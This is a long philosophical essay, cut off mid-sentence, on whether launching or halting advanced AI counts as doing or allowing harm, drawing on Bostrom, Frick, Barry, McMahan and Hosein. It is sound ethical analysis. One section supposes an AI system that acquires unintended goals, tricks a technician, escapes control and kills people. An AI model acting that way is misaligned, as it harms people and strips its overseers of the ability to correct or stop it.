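In Frick's main example, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and there is time to make only one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about a thousand children will die whom the first would have saved. Frick thinks choosing the second is still permissible, because a parent thinking only of her own child could reasonably prefer the small risk of death to the certain injury. If doctors knew in advance which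 thousand children the second vaccine would fail, he thinks they couldn't justify choosing it to those children, although the death toll would be the same.

If building advanced AI improved everybody's prospects, Frick's view would justify it without adding up lives. But people's prospects differ. Bostrom explains that an old or gravely ill person may die before a delayed launch, while someone young and healthy can wait for better odds. People whose lives are miserable have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom adds that if policy gives priority to the worse off, as many theories of justice recommend, that favors launching earlier.

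A made-up example shows how two people can have opposite interests in when advanced AI is launched. Suppose a 20-year-old would live another 60 years without it, and an 85-year-old another five. A successful launch would give each of them 20 extra years. Launching now carries a 20% chance of killing everyone immediately, while waiting ten years would reduce this to 2%. Their expected remaining years are as follows.

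| | Launch now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 20-year-old | 64 | 78.6 |
| 85-year-old | 20 | 5 |

Launching now improves both women's prospects compared with never launching. But the younger woman can object that waiting would give her 14.6 more years than launching now. The older woman won't live to see a later launch, so she loses 15 years if the others wait.

The complaints are almost the same size, so comparing them barely favours either policy. The distinction between doing and allowing could therefore matter here. The younger woman objects to a danger that somebody would impose on her, while the older woman objects to a rescue that would come too late. Someone who accepts the asymmetry will side with the younger woman.

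The asymmetry would have to be stronger if the risk of launching now were 5%. The younger woman would then lose only 2.6 years by not waiting, while the older woman would lose almost 19 years if the others did wait. Siding with the younger woman would require giving her complaint more than seven times as much weight as the older woman's.

Passing the test also isn't enough to establish authority, since a surgeon isn't entitled to operate just because surgery would improve the patient's prospects. Frick's approach is most plausible where people can't make separate choices, as with AI. Even then, a government that could consult people but chose not to would have to explain why.

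### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

A commenter on Bostrom's paper used one of its footnotes to attack the method of judging the gamble by average life expectancy. On Bostrom's simplest model, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. Bostrom notes in the footnote that this figure could equally be the share of the population expected to die. The model therefore scores a gamble with everyone's life the same as killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live about 1,400 years, a plan most people would find horrible.

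The commenter argued that the gamble is, if anything, worse. Under the plan, the survivors could have children and rebuild, but if the gamble fails, nobody is left. So anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the plan, and since the plan is an atrocity, the gamble can't be acceptable.

Bostrom replied that the model was meant to show only that life expectancy would rise under its assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. It leaves out factors such as how benefits are distributed and how much people value additional years once they already have many. He also suggested that there may be reasons to judge killing a random part of the population differently from "allowing technological progress to continue", even if the two score the same. Some people also object to the very unequal results of a lottery, even when it gives everyone an equal chance.

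The commenter replied that the problem doesn't depend on the 97% figure. In one of Bostrom's later models, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 32%. One can again ask whether it would be acceptable to kill 32% of people to extend the lives of the rest.

Bostrom's appeal to "allowing" relies on the distinction that the symmetry objection is supposed to make irrelevant. If killing is harder to justify than allowing progress to continue, then expected life-years alone can't determine whether the risk is justified. "Allowing" also fits a government that stands aside better than it fits a company that builds the system.

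Frick's view also separates the two cases. If officials choose the survivors at random, the plan offers each person the same prospects as the gamble, a 3% chance of 1,400 years of life. That averages 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that Bostrom assumes people have left. But Frick requires each stage of a policy to be justifiable to everyone, given what people know by then. Once officials had drawn the lots, they couldn't justify the killing to the people they were about to kill. The same requirement counts against Kamm's ambulance, whose computer runs over a particular pedestrian.

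A launch that endangers everyone has no stage at which anyone picks out the victims. So Frick's view can condemn the plan and still permit the gamble, at a 97% risk of extinction, if average lifespan is the right measure of people's prospects. That measure is surely wrong, because someone who refuses Bostrom's coin flip can reasonably reject a much worse gamble, however long the lives it offers.

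### Those who would die waiting

A halt would also affect people's lives without most of them having agreed to it. Someone with a cancer that AI might have cured in time has not consented to wait. If everyone could veto any policy that might lead to their death, she could veto the halt and her healthy neighbour could veto the launch, which would rule out both options even though one of them has to happen.

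Majority voting wouldn't protect the dying, because the healthy can always outvote them. On Bostrom's figure of 62 million deaths a year, fewer than 1% of the world's people die in any one year. He worries that a similar problem would arise if the people who control the launch of AI were never very old or very sick. They would prefer to wait a few decades, and by then a new group with its own reasons for waiting would have replaced them.

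Defenders of the asymmetry answer that only imposing a danger requires consent. A passer-by doesn't need a drowning man's permission to walk on. He may have a duty to help, and the man has every right to be angry if he doesn't, but that duty depends on how much the man needs help and what helping would involve. On this view, lack of consent adds nothing to the cancer patient's claim to be rescued, but it is a central part of her neighbour's claim not to be endangered.

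Consent can't replace the distinction between doing and allowing, because the distinction determines whose agreement is needed. Anyone who rejects the distinction will see two people facing death because of a decision neither of them made. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to defend a strict limit by appealing to consent alone.

The cancer patient can also say that she *is* willing to take the risk. A hospital should respect that when she volunteers for an untested drug. But she can't consent for everyone else, and a launch would put them all at risk. Not every patient in her position would want a launch, either. Bostrom himself mentions that an old person with a beloved grandchild may prefer to wait.

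If an elected government orders the halt, the patient at least has a vote, whereas she has none in a company's decision to launch. But people in Nigeria have no vote in an American election, whether they are patients whose cure an American halt would delay or people who fear an American company's AI.

A lack of consent makes a risk harder to justify but doesn't always rule it out. If it did, nobody would be allowed to drive, because driving endangers people who haven't agreed to the risk. If developers could show that a catastrophe was as unlikely as someone's toaster killing the neighbours, the cancer patient's need would clearly be the stronger consideration. If the probability were in the double-digit percentages, as Häggström fears, the patient's neighbour could reasonably refuse to be put at risk for her sake.

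## If an AI system causes a catastrophe, has its developer done harm or allowed it?

The cancer patient's neighbour says that an AI company would endanger her for someone else's sake. The company could reply that it wouldn't be the one to hurt her. If its system escaped control, the system would kill her, and if a terrorist used the system to make a virus, the terrorist would. If the company would at most allow a catastrophe, the asymmetry between doing and allowing harm wouldn't apply, and the company could weigh that danger against the missing cures without giving the danger extra weight.

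*Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* (Woollard, 2019) describes a test from Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland's 2016 book, in which someone does harm if an unbroken sequence links her action to the victim. She enables harm if she acts but no such sequence exists, as when she removes a rock that would have stopped a runaway cart.

Barry and Øverland say that people who do or enable harm "give rise to cost", because without them the victim would have been fine. They therefore think such people should make bigger sacrifices to avoid harm than someone who merely fails to help. They think those who do harm should sacrifice the most, because they have more control over whether anyone suffers than those who enable it.

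### A system that acts against its makers' wishes

Suppose a company trains a system to run laboratories, the system acquires goals nobody intended, and it kills the people who get in its way. The company acted by building and launching the system, and nobody else freely chose the killing. If the system tricked a technician into opening a valve, that wouldn't break the causal chain from the company's action to the deaths, just as a poisoner is still to blame when an unsuspecting waiter carries the glass.

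Barry and Øverland offer a case that counts against a company's defence that it only let the system loose. Sue removes a rock that is holding a cart's wheel at the top of a hill. She does not push the cart, but they say she does harm because she starts the sequence by releasing energy stored in the cart. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports Jonathan Schaffer's similar point that pulling the trigger of many guns fires the bullet by removing a barrier. Woollard objects that the focus on energy is too narrow, because an intact sequence can also run through an online bank transfer or a new law. This correction is useful for software, which might do its worst damage by moving money or issuing orders.

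Perhaps the system's own behaviour breaks the sequence leading from the developer's actions to the harm. Woollard's *The New Trolley Problem* (2023) examines this possibility for driverless cars. She discusses Talbot, Jenkins and Purves, who think such machines are more like earthquakes than like people because they aren't conscious, and so have no beliefs or desires and can't act for reasons. Christian List, by contrast, thinks a machine can have beliefs and desires in the sense that a corporation can, and that engineers could build one that makes moral judgements.

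If the machine isn't an agent, the question is when a person does harm through an object. Quinn imagined a passenger on a train that is taking him to rescue five people. The passenger sees a man on the track and doesn't pull the cord to stop the train. Quinn thought the passenger does harm even though he sits still, because he controls the train and intends it to keep going. By that standard, AI developers usually wouldn't count as doing harm, since they don't intend their systems to kill. But Woollard points out that a driver who freezes while his car skids into a pedestrian doesn't intend to hit her either, and people still say he ran her over, treating the car as an extension of his body.

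Nobody has a settled understanding of who counts as doing what a driverless car does. Woollard suspects that existing concepts may not supply one, so society may have to adopt conventions. She rejects any convention that entirely exempts these machines from the rule against doing harm. If a driverless car is rushing a dying passenger down a narrow road and a pedestrian is trapped in front of it, the car should stop, just as a human driver should. Kamm took a similar view in 2020, according to *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. A machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a person can, so defences of the asymmetry between doing and allowing harm that start from the victim still apply. Defences that start from the agent's point of view may not, because a machine may not have one.

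If List is right and the system is an agent, the company's best defence is probably to compare itself to the parents of a grown man who commits murder. But the company, unlike the parents, builds the agent, sells its labour and decides how thoroughly to test it before release. Woollard also cites Sven Nyholm's proposal that humans share in what a machine does as long as they can adjust it and switch it off. Humans could no longer do this with a system that took over, but I would be surprised if any sensible convention made a company less responsible because it had launched something it couldn't switch off.

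Woollard's argument gives the asymmetry less support when it comes to the permission to allow harm. That permission protects people from having to put their bodies at the service of others. This protection doesn't apply to an empty car, so the law could require the car to put itself in harm's way to save a pedestrian. Likewise, a company that already has a safe system capable of saving lives has a weaker excuse for withholding it than a bystander has for not diving into a river to save someone.

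### A user who misuses the system

Now suppose the system does what users tell it, and one user has it help him design a virus, which he then releases. This time the company's conduct leads to harm only through another person's free and informed choice.

Barry (2019), in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, discusses a country that sells arms to a dictator, who uses them to terrorise his people. He says the seller contributes to the harm by enabling it, and that knowingly providing the means is a particularly bad way to contribute. An AI company is more like a shop that has millions of customers and can't tell which one is the murderer. But it can foresee that some will try to use its AI to kill, and it can test how much the AI would help them. The people whom the virus kills would have been fine without the company, just as they would have been without the terrorist. Someone who dies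 of an ordinary cancer would still have died if the company that failed to invent a cure had never existed.

On this view, the risk of misuse needs a stronger justification than forgone benefits do, but a weaker one than the risk that the system itself will kill people. As a hypothetical example, a regulator might multiply expected deaths by 10 when the developer does the harm and by 3 when it enables the harm. A release would then have to avert more than 10,000 deaths to justify 1,000 expected deaths from loss of control, and more than 3,000 to justify 1,000 expected deaths from misuse.

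Other philosophers would not accept the middle category. Foot and Samuel Rickless treat removing a barrier as a way of allowing harm. If supplying a weapon also counts as allowing harm, the stricter standard for doing harm doesn't cover misuse. Quinn and Bennett treat removing a barrier as doing harm. Jeff McMahan thinks the classification depends on who provided the barrier, whether it needs further effort to maintain, and whether it is already working. On his view, if a firefighter sets up a net for someone who has jumped from a burning building and the person's enemy snatches it away, the enemy kills the person. If the firefighter moves the net to catch five others instead, she only allows the death.

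A hacker who strips the safeguards from another company's model resembles the enemy. A company that turns off its own safeguards seems to resemble the firefighter, but this comparison is too favorable to the company, because the firefighter didn't start the fire. The danger that the safeguards hold back exists only because the company built the model.

### Many companies at once

A catastrophe might also have no single source. For example, ten companies might install their systems in banks, power grids and armies until people can no longer take back control, even though no one company's systems would have been enough to cause this.

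If every company's part in a catastrophe is necessary, Barry would judge each as strictly as if it had acted alone. He imagines people who each tip waste into a river and together poison Sally, who lives downstream. If one of them, Susan, knows that her waste will make the difference between Sally living and dying, she may not add it, even to save two other people, and even if it takes a hundred loads to kill Sally. If ten people pollute the river and any five would have been enough to kill Sally, each still contributes to her death, and Barry says we would scoff at anyone who pleaded that she would have died anyway. But he thinks Susan still has only a weaker reason not to contribute in this case, because holding back wouldn't save Sally, and so she may add her waste if that saves two others.

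Polkamp (2019), in *Individual contributions to collective harm*, doubts that Barry and Øverland can explain why an individual's contribution is wrong. In one of their stories, Tom and fifty others each shovel a load of garden waste into a lake, and the rising water drowns Robinson on his island. Forty loads are enough to drown him, so if people take turns, the last eleven contribute nothing. Barry and Øverland say that Tom should refrain because his waste may be among the loads that drown Robinson. Polkamp replies that a mere chance of that is easily outweighed, and that belonging to a group that causes harm isn't the same as causing it. In a case as large as climate change, one person's share may be too small to explain why joining in is wrong.

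Barry answers that the polluters plainly owe Sally compensation, and that others may use force to stop them. Imposing either on each polluter seems hard to justify if none of them had done wrong. Nobody could be compensated after an extinction, but the point about force supports regulating each AI company even when its own contribution would make no difference. Polkamp's worry about tiny shares is also less serious for AI, because the few companies building the most capable systems are more like the ten polluters than like the world's motorists.

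A company whose systems help to crowd out human control is part of the sequence of events that causes the harm, while one whose launch merely tempts a rival to skip its safety tests is further removed, because the rival could have refused.

### "A rival would build it anyway"

In one of Howard-Snyder's examples, an assassin named Sassan kills Victor, though a colleague would have shot Victor if Sassan had hesitated. In a similar example, an SS officer named Franz tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed home, his friend Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. The prisoner would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that Franz merely allowed the death. Howard-Snyder adds that Hans's readiness "in no way diminishes Franz's wrongdoing".

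*Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports Bennett's reply that Sassan at least determined *when* Victor died. To block this reply, Howard-Snyder had to change the story so that the other assassin's bullet would have killed Victor at exactly the same moment. AI companies don't launch their systems at exactly the same moment. If one company's system kills everyone six months before a rival's would have, it takes half a year of life from each of eight billion people, or four billion years in total. It also removes six months in which somebody might have stopped the rival.

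Barry's view that Susan has a weaker reason to refrain is compatible with Howard-Snyder's verdict on Franz, because Susan is saving two lives while Franz has no good reason for what he does. As with Rachels's two drownings, we can't see the effect of a factor that makes an act easier to justify when the agent has no justification at all. So being replaceable may make building easier to justify for a company that has a serious reason to build, even though the company still does harm. The company must really be replaceable, though. Susan *knows* that enough of the others will pollute. If each company goes ahead only because it expects the others to, an agreement to stop would remove the excuse for all of them.

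People who worry about AI risk have debated a more ambitious defence in online forums, that joining the race makes everyone safer. Defenders argue that a murder victim would otherwise have lived, whereas if a careful company drops out, others will carry on and everyone may die anyway. They add that a company near the front can press for better safety practices and laws. They compare such a company to a surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation on a dying patient, or a country that keeps nuclear weapons because its enemies have them. Some concede that a company would be reckless if it were the only one in the race and could end the danger by stopping.

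Their opponents answer that if several gangs are planning to murder Bob, you may not murder him yourself by a method slightly less likely to succeed. The surgeon needs the patient's consent. A general who insists that war is inevitable will never take responsibility for starting one, and AI development is not inevitable, since governments could ban the largest training runs. The opponents also distrust the calculation itself, since people follow rules against lying and killing partly because they are bad at predicting the consequences of breaking them. One opponent would judge a company less harshly if it loudly announced that it might be building a doomsday machine and campaigned for governments to shut down the whole industry, itself included. That would be something like asking for consent, though a government's failure to act is poor evidence that the public agrees.

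The murder analogy leaves something out, because murdering Bob wouldn't make him any safer. The harm multiplier gives a better idea of what is in dispute. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careful company stays out. If it joins, rivals copy its safeguards and the risk from their systems falls to 10%, but its own system adds another 5%. The total falls to 15%, treating the risks as simply adding up. The company has prevented ten percentage points of risk that others would have imposed, and imposed five itself. It may therefore join only if

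10 > 5 × k,

which means that k must be less than 2. A consequentialist would tell the company to join, and someone who sets k at 10 would tell it to stay out. The asymmetry doesn't forbid joining in every case, but it requires much more than a small net reduction in risk. Everyone's prospects improve in this example, as they did in the town with Kamm's ambulance, and that wasn't enough to justify buying the ambulance.

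The figures would also come from the company that wants to build. If it estimated the risk from its own system at 1% instead of 5%, with the other figures unchanged, it could join even with a multiplier of 9. Some companies' safety policies already make allowances for risk that rivals have created, so an optimistic estimate could affect what a company decides.

### A company whose system is already in use

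One morning a woman puts poison in a teapot that a man drinks from every afternoon. She can still warn him. If she keeps quiet, her silence only allows what she did that morning to become a killing. Philosophers call this letting oneself do harm.

Jason Hanna argues that letting oneself do harm is neither ordinary doing nor ordinary allowing. Suppose the woman can either warn the man or save five strangers from drowning. Rescuers should normally save the larger number, but Hanna thinks she must warn her own victim. *Letting Climate Change* (Unruh 2021) discusses a version with two strangers in a shallow pond, which prompts the same intuition. Now suppose that five people are about to drink the tea, and the woman can reach them only by driving over an unconscious man on a mountain track. If she had to kill either one person or five, she should kill one. Yet it seems she may not drive over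 him. So letting oneself do harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it, but easier than doing it.

Suppose a company discovers that a model already in use gives real help to people making biological weapons. Hanna's first verdict implies that the company should withdraw or repair the model before doing other work, even work that would save more lives. Barry similarly holds that someone who carelessly knocks a person into a pool must make very large sacrifices to get him out, larger than those required of someone who carelessly failed to warn him. If hospitals have come to depend on the model, withdrawing it might also lead to deaths. But by McMahan's test the company would only be allowing those deaths, because it provides the service and the service needs its continued effort to run.

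Hanna's second verdict counts against a company that wants to build a more powerful system to protect people from its last one. Releasing the earlier system gives the company a strong duty to remove the danger, but doesn't entitle it to expose people to a new danger. The analogy is imperfect, because the woman would certainly hit the man on the track, while the new system might hurt nobody.

Ingmar Persson finds the whole pattern hard to defend. He sees no reason why what a person is doing now should matter most. He also finds it self-indulgent to give a killing more weight because it would be one's own, since the victims of other people's killings have just as much at stake. Unruh treats such cases as unusual cases of allowing harm, and separately argues that one's own agency matters. Persson's challenge is serious for a company that could save more lives by helping to repair a rival's model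 than by repairing its own. A regulator doesn't face the same difficulty, because it released neither model and can start with the more dangerous one.

How much a company can do at this stage depends on how it released the model. If the model runs on the company's own computers, the company can turn it off. If the company has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can't call back the copies. The time to prevent harm is then before publication, just as a poisoner who knows she won't be able to reach the man later has to stop before she fills the pot.

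## Would halting AI development itself be a harm done?

A company that stops work before building anything dangerous harms nobody through its systems. But its work might have cured people who will now die. The reply to the symmetry objection assumes that the company allows these deaths rather than causing them. In 2026, two people argued about that assumption in the comments on Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence.

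One commenter, who favoured faster development, wrote that a pause would cause grave harm to billions of living people by delaying medical progress. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) similarly bases its case for speed largely on benefits to people alive today. The commenter argued that anyone who blocked a cure that would have saved the commenter from cancer would have harmed the commenter, even if they called it a forgone benefit. The other commenter, who defended regulation, replied that people sue the factory whose carcinogen gave them cancer, but not the scientist who retired a year before they would have discovered the cure, or the agency that refused a grant.

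The critic of a pause then compared a ban to holding a gun to a surgeon's head. A gunman who stops the surgeon from saving your life has harmed you, and so, the critic argued, has a government that stops AI companies by force. The defender of regulation agreed about the gunman but denied that force is what makes his act a harm. A surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation also harms the patient, without forcing anyone. And someone who forces a scientist to retire harms the scientist, but not the people her discoveries might have helped.

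Part of this dispute was about the word "harm". The defender later conceded that anyone who dies suffers a harm, but held that the disease is responsible for it, not the regulator, and that saying regulation *does* harm would therefore set too high a bar for justifying it. The critic accepted that merely declining to advance medicine is fundamentally different from blocking it, so their substantive disagreement was about bans.

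### Stopping one's own work

McMahan's test for removing a barrier to harm supports what they agreed on. According to *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he holds that a person who removes a barrier merely allows harm if she provided the barrier herself and it either needs more from her or isn't working yet. In one of his cases, similar to Bennett's story of the cancelled payment, your accountant is about to sign away a tenth of your income by mistake, which would save lives in a remote village, and you phone to stop him. You merely allow the resulting deaths, even though people die because of your call.

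A company that stops developing AI is in much the same position as a donor who phones an accountant to cancel a planned gift. Any cure would have come from the company's own staff and computers after years more work, and it doesn't yet protect anyone. Shutting down a data centre is an action, but so is the donor's phone call, so the fact that stopping requires an action doesn't by itself make it a harm done.

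The surgeon who walks out is different because he has already cut the patient open, and because she might have gone to another surgeon if he had refused at the start. A company would be in a similar position if it persuaded hospitals to abandon older treatments and then withdrew the replacement, because patients would be worse off than if the company had never existed. But a company that has only hoped to find a cure hasn't made anyone worse off in this way, so when it stops, it allows harm rather than doing it.

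A government that declines to fund AI also resembles the person who phones the accountant, except that the money isn't the officials' own, and sick taxpayers have some claim on it. The defender of regulation made a related exception for research the public has already paid for, and a government that locked those results away would be hard to excuse. But refusing a new grant only allows harm. Officials need a better reason to refuse than a private donor would, but they will often have one, because the same money could buy vaccines.

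### Is an uninvented cure a safety net?

A ban is harder to classify, because the government stops other people from helping. On McMahan's rule, the enemy who snatches away the firefighter's net kills the falling man, because the enemy didn't provide the net. A government that bans AI didn't provide the companies' research either, so if a future cure counts as a barrier to disease, the ban does harm rather than allows it.

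Halting AI development probably doesn't count as doing harm. Police who seize a finished drug on its way to a hospital do harm, like the enemy who removes the net. McMahan's rule also covers a barrier that isn't working yet, such as a net set up before anyone has jumped. But a cure that a company might discover, using a system it hasn't built, is more like a net that someone might one day learn to make. Woollard's account, on which it matters whose barrier was removed, supports the same conclusion, because an undiscovered cure doesn't belong to anyone.

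This doesn't fully answer the critic, though. Suppose the enemy never touches a net but locks the fire station an hour before the fire. He hasn't removed a barrier that was already in place, yet he has plainly done something worse than stand by. The defender's remark that nobody has a right to the fruits of scientists' labour doesn't answer the critic either. A drowning man may have no right to a stranger's rope, but if the stranger decides to throw it, the drowning man can complain about anyone who pins the stranger's arms.

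Matthew Hanser puts such cases in a separate category, preventing people from being saved, which he thinks is neither doing harm nor merely allowing it. Other things being equal, it is no worse than allowing harm, but it is worse when the resources the victim needs don't belong to the person who withholds them. A doctor who takes a patient off a respirator to save five others is using equipment that the hospital has the right to allocate, but a government that bans AI development interferes with other people's computers and staff. On Hanser's view, a ban therefore needs more justification than a refusal to fund. Barry and Øverland's category of enabling harm leads to a similar result, because the government acts but no complete causal process runs from its law to the patient's tumour.

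Rickless, who counts every removal of a barrier as allowing harm, rejects these intermediate verdicts. He thinks people judge the enemy with the net more harshly because of his malice. If a passer-by moved the net to save five others, Rickless would say he only allowed the first man's death. Legislators who vote for a halt presumably bear cancer patients no malice, so by the same reasoning they would only be allowing deaths. But malice doesn't explain why most people would hold an official responsible for more than a failure to help if he closed the fire station to save money, knowing that a fire had started.

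Timothy Hall puts cases of this kind in a separate category, denials of resources. He argues that their moral status depends largely on who has a right to the resource, which matters much less when one person pushes another off a roof. He also thinks that the rules about denying resources, unlike those against ordinary killing, don't come from rights that people have before there is any political order. This gives a government more room to limit how people use what they own. Owning petrol doesn't entitle a man to store tons of it beneath a block of flats, and owning computers may not entitle a company to build something that could kill everyone. But a government needs a reason for the limit, such as the danger to other people. If rewriting property law were enough to justify a limit, a government could justify closing the insulin factories by declaring that nobody had a right to run them.

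### Rescues that endanger others

The gunman's conduct is so clearly wrong partly because the surgeon endangers nobody except a patient who has agreed to the operation. If the surgeon could save her only by releasing a gas that might kill everyone else on the ward, a police officer who stopped him at gunpoint would not seem to have killed her.

In *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, the philosopher Adam Hosein uses a case like Quinn's, in which a driver can reach five drowning people only by running over a man lying in the road. The driver must not do this. In Hosein's case, an officer parks across the road to stop him, and the five drown. They would have lived if the officer had stayed at home. The officer was still right to block the road, although someone who only counted deaths would condemn him. The five had a claim to help, but not to help that involved running someone over, so he didn't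 deprive them of anything they could demand.

A ban on dangerous AI can be defended in the same way. It prevents some people from being saved, which would normally need a stronger justification than not saving them. But if the companies have no right to impose the risk, patients who would benefit are not entitled to have them impose it.

This defence depends on how large the risk is. If the driver had a one-in-a-million chance of hitting anybody, an officer who blocked the road would do the drowning people a terrible wrong. A government that bans systems about as dangerous as a household appliance therefore resembles the gunman, while one that bans systems with a double-digit percentage chance of causing extinction resembles the officer. The critic of a pause admitted that the case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low. The number of people who need rescuing also matters,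 and if a million were drowning, perhaps the officer should let the driver through.

### Does a government ever merely allow harm?

Some legal theorists would reject any distinction between a government's ban and its refusal to fund. In a 2005 article on capital punishment, Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued that governments can't excuse preventable deaths as mere omissions. In their main example, as Hosein describes it, each execution would deter 18 murders. A government can adopt a package of policies that punishes murder with long prison sentences, or one that adds the death penalty. It acts either way, and it knows which package will lead to more deaths. Sunstein and Vermeule conclude that a government that rejects the death penalty is as causally involved in the additional murders as it would be in an execution.

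If they are right, a government choosing between a halt and further development must give equal weight to deaths from delayed cures and deaths from AI. That would support the symmetry objection, but it would not necessarily favor AI companies, because the government would be as responsible for a catastrophe it permitted as for the deaths that followed a halt.

Hosein replies that having to act doesn't turn allowing harm into doing it. If your car mounts the pavement, you have to turn the wheel to avoid killing a pedestrian, but that doesn't make killing him any easier to justify. The government also doesn't do harm merely because fewer people would have died if it had acted differently. The driver who stops for the man in the road hasn't killed the five, although they would have lived if he had driven on.

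Perhaps governments differ from drivers because their decisions affect so many lives. A cigarette tax changes where people work and live, and therefore who meets a murderer. Hosein points out that the decisions of churches, banks and sports clubs also have such effects, and nobody calls those decisions killings. He gives two reasons for this, that the deaths are remote from the decisions and that someone else freely chooses to commit the murder. Only the first reason applies to a government that bans AI, because nobody chooses to cause the deaths from diseases that AI might have cured. Both may apply to a government that permits AI, because a company has to choose to build the dangerous system.

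If governments can merely allow harm, the asymmetry between doing and allowing would favour AI companies over supporters of a halt. A government that leaves companies alone would be allowing the risk they impose, while one that bans their work would be actively preventing rescues. Suppose a ban would avert 1,000 expected deaths from AI and lead to 500 from delayed cures. If deaths from prevented rescues counted three times as heavily as deaths allowed, the 500 would count as 1,500, and the government would have to permit development.

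The example of the officer at the roadside shows what is wrong with this calculation. He asks whether the driver may run the man over and enforces the answer, rather than asking whether he himself would be doing or allowing harm. A government can enforce people's rights against companies in the same way, in which case the asymmetry applies to what the companies do. The asymmetry can also apply to what the government does. Hosein holds that people share responsibility for a wrong when they encourage it or deliberately provide the means. A government that pays for a dangerous system helps to impose the risk, so the asymmetry counts in favour of refusing to fund it.

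### What a government owes its citizens

Sunstein and Vermeule also argue that a government has a special responsibility to protect its citizens' lives. Robert Goodin similarly argued that public officials have to dirty their hands for the greater good. People expect a government, but not a passer-by, to fund cancer research.

Hosein first answers with a case from the legal philosopher Michael Moore. A father poisons his eight-year-old son with Halloween sweets to collect on a life insurance policy. The mother has an antidote but withholds it because she has a policy of her own. Both parents have a special duty to the boy, yet Moore thinks the father is more to blame. The case is weak evidence, because neither parent has any more justification than Smith and Jones had at the bathtub.

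Hosein also argues that a duty to protect someone strengthens the reasons against harming him as well as the reasons to help him. A bodyguard fails if he lets someone punch his employer, but also if he punches his employer himself. Hosein infers that a government's special duties leave the balance between harming and helping unchanged. That doesn't follow if the duty adds the same amount to each side. Suppose killing someone normally has a weight of ten and failing to save someone has a weight of one, and a duty to protect adds five to both. The weights become fifteen and six, so killing one citizen to save three, which was forbidden before, is now permissible.

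His better argument is that nobody can acquire a duty to violate someone else's rights. If you promise a friend an iPod that belongs to your neighbour, you don't acquire a duty to hand it over, because it isn't yours. Likewise, a bodyguard's contract doesn't entitle him to break a stranger's leg to protect his client. So a government's duty to its own cancer patients can't entitle it to expose other people, at home or abroad, to a risk they have a right not to bear.

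Those patients may still have a complaint about a ban. Hosein imagines that someone ties your hands and an attacker then breaks your legs with a baseball bat. The person who tied your hands shares responsibility for the injury because you couldn't defend yourself. Governments similarly forbid people to enforce their own rights, but Hosein thinks this wrongs nobody as long as the restriction is fair and makes each citizen more secure. A halt might not meet that condition, because it could make a healthy 20-year-old much safer while taking away an 85-year-old's only chance of a cure. Hosein also mentions that a government that locks up a criminal must then feed him and protect him from other inmates. By the same reasoning, a government that stops companies from looking for a cure should do more to find one by safer means.

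Human rights law supports both the patient and the people a catastrophe would threaten. It forbids governments to take life arbitrarily and requires them to protect life from other threats. It doesn't bind private companies directly, but *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the duty to protect life requires governments to regulate AI whoever builds it. The threat doesn't have to come from a person, since the European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to a natural disaster. It doesn't have to be imminent either. The United Nations Human Rights Committee has considered a threat from rising seas that was ten to fifteen years away, and says that a government can breach the duty even if nobody dies.

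Other rulings are less helpful to their argument. In cases where the police had failed to protect particular people from attack, the European Court asked whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk". A catastrophe of unknown probability might not meet that test. Druzin and colleagues reply that the law has since moved towards precaution against grave but uncertain threats, though when the committee explicitly endorsed precaution, it was discussing the environment.

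The same duty covers disease. The committee lists AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria among the threats governments should address, and UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, urges governments to use AI to improve health. A cancer patient could therefore cite the right to life to oppose a halt, just as her neighbour could cite it to oppose a launch. But the committee asks governments for due diligence, which means reasonable efforts, not guaranteed success. A government could plausibly meet that standard by funding hospitals, ordinary research and narrower medical AI, without permitting the most dangerous systems.

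When a government takes life, the committee asks whether less harmful means were available. That question is also worth asking about a halt to AI development, even though a halt isn't a killing. If banning the most capable general-purpose systems would remove most of the danger, a government that also banned a program that only designs cancer drugs would be forcibly stopping work that could save lives, when a less harmful option was available.

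## What does the asymmetry cost in expected outcomes?

A rule against doing harm changes what an agent should do only when it forbids the act with the best expected outcome. When it does, some people die, or lose years of life, because the agent followed the rule. Consequentialists question what anyone gains in return, since a woman who dies because a cure came too late is no better off for knowing that nobody poisoned her.

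A rule against doing harm sometimes makes everybody's prospects worse. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* discusses a case from a paper by Kowalczyk, in which three people are inside suitcases. Two are at the bottom of a track and will die unless somebody pushes the third off the top, which would kill him. Nobody knows who is where. Pushing would cut each person's risk of death from two-thirds to one-third, so all three would vote for it. A deontologist who forbids the push doubles everyone's chance of dying to uphold a rule meant to protect them. One who permits it accepts that people may break a constraint when this is in everyone's interest ex ante, and must then explain what is wrong with Kamm's ambulance, which also improved everyone's prospects. A launch of superintelligence might raise the same problem, except that the people affected, unlike those in the suitcases,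 can be asked whether they agree.

Bruns (2021) describes two puzzles for defenders of constraints. First, if a constraint is meant to prevent harm, it seems irrational to keep it when breaking it would prevent more harm, so its defenders must appeal to some value that reducing harm can't promote. Second, when many people face severe harm, it seems inappropriate to care about anything other than reducing it. Bruns replies that constraints give priority to people's moral standing over what might happen to them, which is close to Quinn's idea that a person's body must not belong to the human community. This reply explains what people gain from accepting a worse expected outcome, but a regulator would still want to know how much worse the outcome would be.

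### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it, and counts only people who are already alive. He assumes that without superintelligence they have 40 years left on average, which is roughly the difference between the world's life expectancy at birth (73) and its median age (a little over 30). After a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. One divided by 0.0007 is about 1,400, so people could expect to live another 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone at once. If the probability of failure is x, launching raises life expectancy when

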